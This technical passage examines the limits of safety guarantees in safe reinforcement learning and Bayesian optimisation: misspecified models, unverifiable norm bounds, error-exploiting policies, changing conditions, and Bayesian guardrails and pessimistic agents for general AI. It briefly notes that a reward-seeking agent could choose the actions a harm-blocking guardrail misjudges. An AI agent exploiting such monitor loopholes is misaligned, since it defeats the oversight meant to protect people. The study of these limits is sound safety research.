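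Neither figure means that an episode has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Even on a good ledge, the robot has only a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 crossings without a fall. After ten safe crossings, the ledge is 96 per cent likely to be good, and the chance of completing the next 100 without a fall is therefore 87 per cent. A confidence set that bounds only the expected cost has the same limitation. Across 100 different ledges, the expected number of falls was one, but the chance of at least one fall was 63 per cent.

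A designer who wants a 95 per cent chance of one safe episode has to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure. For example, the designer can allow 2.5 per cent for a misleading dataset and set the safety budget at 0.025 expected unsafe steps. The union bound then gives 95 per cent, but the budget is far stricter than most experiments use.

### A model that μ omits

So far μ has contained a good ledge and a bad one. Now suppose the real ledge is icy and the robot falls an average of 40 times in 100 crossings. The table compares a μ that omits the icy ledge with one that gives it a plausibility of 1 per cent and scales the other two down to match.

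| Operator | Risk if μ omits ice | Risk if μ gives ice 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| VaR at 85% confidence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| CVaR, worst 15% of models | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Worst case | 9.1 | 40 |

A risk operator only reweights the models that μ covers, so it can't account for a model that μ leaves out. If μ omits ice, even the worst-case operator gives less than a quarter of the real figure.

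Adding ice to μ makes it a conservative prior, but this helps only if the operator is strict enough. CVaR reaches 40 only when it averages over the worst 1 per cent of models or fewer. A drawback is that, with a budget of 4 falls, the Wang transform now rejects a job it approved before, although 99 per cent of ledges have no ice.

Updating on data doesn't fix a model that leaves out the true case. After four falls in ten crossings, a robot whose model includes only good and bad ledges is almost certain that it is on a bad one. It then predicts a fall on 9.1 per cent of crossings, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

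An online check can catch this by testing whether any candidate explains the data. On a bad ledge, the probability of four or more falls in ten crossings is only 0.9 per cent, so the robot could suspend its policy if it falls that often. On an icy ledge, the check would trigger within the first ten crossings 62 per cent of the time. But by then the robot would have fallen at least four times, so the check is useful only if those falls do no lasting damage.

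A simpler fallback is to stop after the first fall. This limits the robot to one fall on any ledge, including kinds nobody thought of. But the robot then abandons about 10 per cent of its 100-crossing jobs on good ledges. The rule works only if one fall is acceptable and the robot can stop safely.

### A constant that data cannot certify

The error bounds for Gaussian processes assume that the unknown function's norm, a measure of its complexity, is at most B. Data can show that B is too small but generally can't show that it is large enough. The smoothest function that passes through the data has a norm no larger than the true function's, so B is too small if it is less than that norm. But the true function may also have a sharp bump between two data points, which adds to its norm without changing any observation. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization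 and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently can't derive a reliable value of B from what they normally know about a system.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when B is wrong. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by trial and error, running one setting per trial and measuring its performance, which must never fall below a threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm, tries only settings that its error bound shows to be safe.

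Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of 100 generated test functions with a norm of exactly 10. When the error bound was calculated from B, it was allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure. Final performance is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value that the algorithm covered.

| Basis for safety | Search never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
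|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5, too small | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20, too large | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Limit on slope and noise | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function. With B = 2.5, the rate of unsafe runs on the worst function was 13.4 per cent, well above the promised 1 per cent, although the average across functions was only 0.9 per cent. The version with this incorrect B also performed better than the correct one, so a designer who tunes B for performance will tend to make it too small.

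The first row shows the common practice of multiplying the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a fixed number, such as 2, instead of the calculated multiplier. This removes the guarantee, and it had the worst safety record of the five.

Setting B deliberately high preserved safety here, but with B at twice its true value, the search never started in two-thirds of runs. Overestimating B can be an even bigger problem when the dynamics are learned. In the lemma that Vignola and colleagues use, raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies the required number of sampled models by about 400 for a system with four state dimensions. With a larger B, the starting policy must also be safe under a wider range of models.

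Instead of B, the guarantee in the last row needs a limit on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply performance can change with the setting. Suppose a trial measures a performance of 8, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 and the safety threshold is 5. Every setting within (8 − 0.5 − 5)/2 = 1.25 units of the one tried is then certain to be safe.

Engineers can interpret a slope more easily than a norm, but the value they choose for it can still be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true test functions, which are unknown for a real system, and added 10 per cent. They also note that estimating it from data requires trials that must be safe too. In a dynamics model, errors can also multiply over time. If the distance between two states can double at each step, an error of 1 mm can grow to about a metre in ten steps.

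### Can data at least estimate the norm?

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the data and take a high value from the range of their norms. They prove that this value exceeds the true norm with a stated probability, assuming that the true norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. The frequentist bound therefore depends on an assumption much like a prior, and a true function rougher than the random ones may be outside the bound.

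*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) measures how the norm of the fitted function grows as the data points become denser, and extrapolates to the norm's limit. This has a firmer theoretical basis, but the function must be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the designer must be able to sample it safely and without noise. Such sampling can be possible when approximating a controller that a computer can already calculate, but a robot that is still learning its dynamics cannot sample them this way.

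The kernel may also be wrong. In their 2021 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2. They then fitted each function from 10,000 datasets using a length scale of 0.5, which assumes that the functions vary more slowly than they do. The bound failed more often than its guaranteed maximum rate on 6 of the 50 functions when that rate was 1 per cent, and on 13 when it was 0.01 per cent.

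No such failures appeared with test functions generated in the more usual way, by adding up a few kernel functions. A bound can therefore pass a large test because the test functions are too easy.

The wider bound, which allows for a wrong kernel, contained every function in every repetition. But it was about 95 units wide on average, and the designer already knew before collecting any data that the functions could only take values between −2 and 2, a range 4 units wide.

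A better precaution is to choose a length scale that is too short. Fiedler and colleagues state that the original bound then holds unchanged. The designer should also raise B, because shortening the length scale can increase the function's norm. With one input, the norm can grow by a factor of up to √(0.5/0.2) ≈ 1.6 when the length scale drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Policies that exploit errors

A model can be right on average and still mislead a search for the best policy. Suppose a designer compares 100 policies, each with a true average of 3 falls, and the budget is 2. The model's estimates are unbiased, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any one policy has only a 2.3 per cent chance of appearing to meet the budget, but there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will appear to, in which case the search will pick a policy that actually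 exceeds the budget.

Similarly, training a single policy favours actions that the model predicts will go well. Some of these actions look good only because the model is wrong, as with the overestimated rewards in *Biased Dreams*.

One solution is to require the error limits to hold for all the policies at once. In the example, 95 per cent confidence in one policy requires a margin of 0.82 falls. For all 100, the union bound raises the margin to 1.65, so a policy passes only if the model predicts at most 0.35 falls. Training a neural network in effect compares far more than 100 policies. With a confidence set, there is no need to count them, because the set limits the model's error at every state and action. That limit applies to any policy the search finds, which is one reason such sets are so wide.

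An exact posterior also remains correct for whichever policy the search selects, provided the prior is right. In practice, programs replace the posterior with a few samples. A policy trained on five sampled networks may stay within the budget on all five but exceed it on a sixth. The designer can check for this by testing the finished policy on models not used in training, but this won't reveal an error that all the models share.

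### Conditions that change after the data are gathered

A large dataset can make a robot slow to detect a change. Suppose a good ledge turns bad after 100 safe crossings. The robot needs at least three falls before it again assigns the bad model a higher probability than the good one. If the change comes after 1,000 safe crossings, it needs at least 22. The robot's calculation is correct for a ledge that never changes, but this ledge has changed. Confidence sets that assume a fixed function have the same problem, because old data keep them narrow around dynamics that no longer exist.

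The designer can instead choose a prior that allows for the ledge changing. If the robot assumes that a good ledge has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad before each crossing, the bad model's plausibility never falls much below 1 per cent. A single fall then raises it to about 50 per cent. But on a ledge that stays good, the robot permanently predicts about twice the real risk of a fall.

A monitor that hands over to a fallback controller can also respond to changes, as Fisac and colleagues' drone did when a fan blew on it. This works only if the fallback is safe under the new conditions. Ice, for example, affects an emergency stop as much as normal walking. Frequent handovers also reduce performance, and they left Goodall's hopping robot standing still.

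### A Bayesian guardrail for general agents

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers whether similar guarantees could apply to agents in any environment, without a short list of states or a simulator. It studies a guardrail, a program that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail keeps a posterior over candidate theories, which may describe any process that generates the data, and looks for one that is both plausible and pessimistic.

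If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. After enough data, the true probability of harm is at most the probability predicted by the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

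A second theorem does not require independence. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δw, where w is the prior plausibility of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step.

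The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's plausibility has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, its plausibility stays above α and the guardrail keeps the theory.

Suppose the bad model of the ledge is true. Its prior plausibility is 0.1, so with δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. If the first 33 crossings were all safe, the bad model's plausibility would fall below 0.005, and the guardrail could then discard it. The probability of 33 safe crossings on a bad ledge is 4.3 per cent, just under the 5 per cent that δ permits.

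The designer therefore needs to know a lower limit for w, which is small when the list of theories is long. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally plausible settings, so 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like an ordinary average over the posterior, but the theorem gives no guarantee for α above 1/1,024.

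The experiment also shows why a high rate of correct bounds can be misleading. With a large α, the estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but they were usually too low for actions with a 50 per cent chance of harm. The high success rate came from less dangerous actions. An agent seeking high rewards could choose the actions for which the guardrail fails, and Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes as an open problem.

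Even a perfect estimate limits the risk of only one action at a time, so with a limit of 10 per cent per action, the risk over an episode of 25 actions could reach 93 per cent.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent itself cautious. At each step, the agent adds models to a set, most plausible first, until the set covers all but a small share ε of its posterior. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across that set. It can also ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose the action, and does so more readily when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent would.

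The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, even if nobody has told the agent which events are bad. For any such event E, the agent's list of models includes one that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Both models predict the same observations until E happens, so no earlier data can distinguish them. While the agent still considers the zero-reward model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action or asks the mentor.

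If w_E is the prior plausibility of the zero-reward model, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

ε/w_E.

Suppose w_E is one in a million. To keep this probability below 1 per cent, ε must be at most one in 100 million, so the agent has to consider extremely implausible models. Letting the mentor act first can make the true model more plausible, but it can't change the ratio between that model's plausibility and the zero-reward model's.

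The theorem doesn't require a small set of states, and it allows the environment to change over time. In both respects, it suits general agents better than the methods for robots do. But the agent's list of models must include the true environment and give it a positive prior probability. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by including every model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, which makes the posterior intractable to calculate. The event must also be simple enough for a program within those limits to detect.

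The caution also applies to useful events that have never happened. As ε approaches 0, the probability that the agent takes only actions the mentor might take approaches 1. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among these actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose that one more often.

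Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Both results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that finite bounds on lost reward are impossible in general environments, because one wrong action can trap the agent permanently. An owner therefore can't use the theorems to work out how long the mentor will have to remain available.
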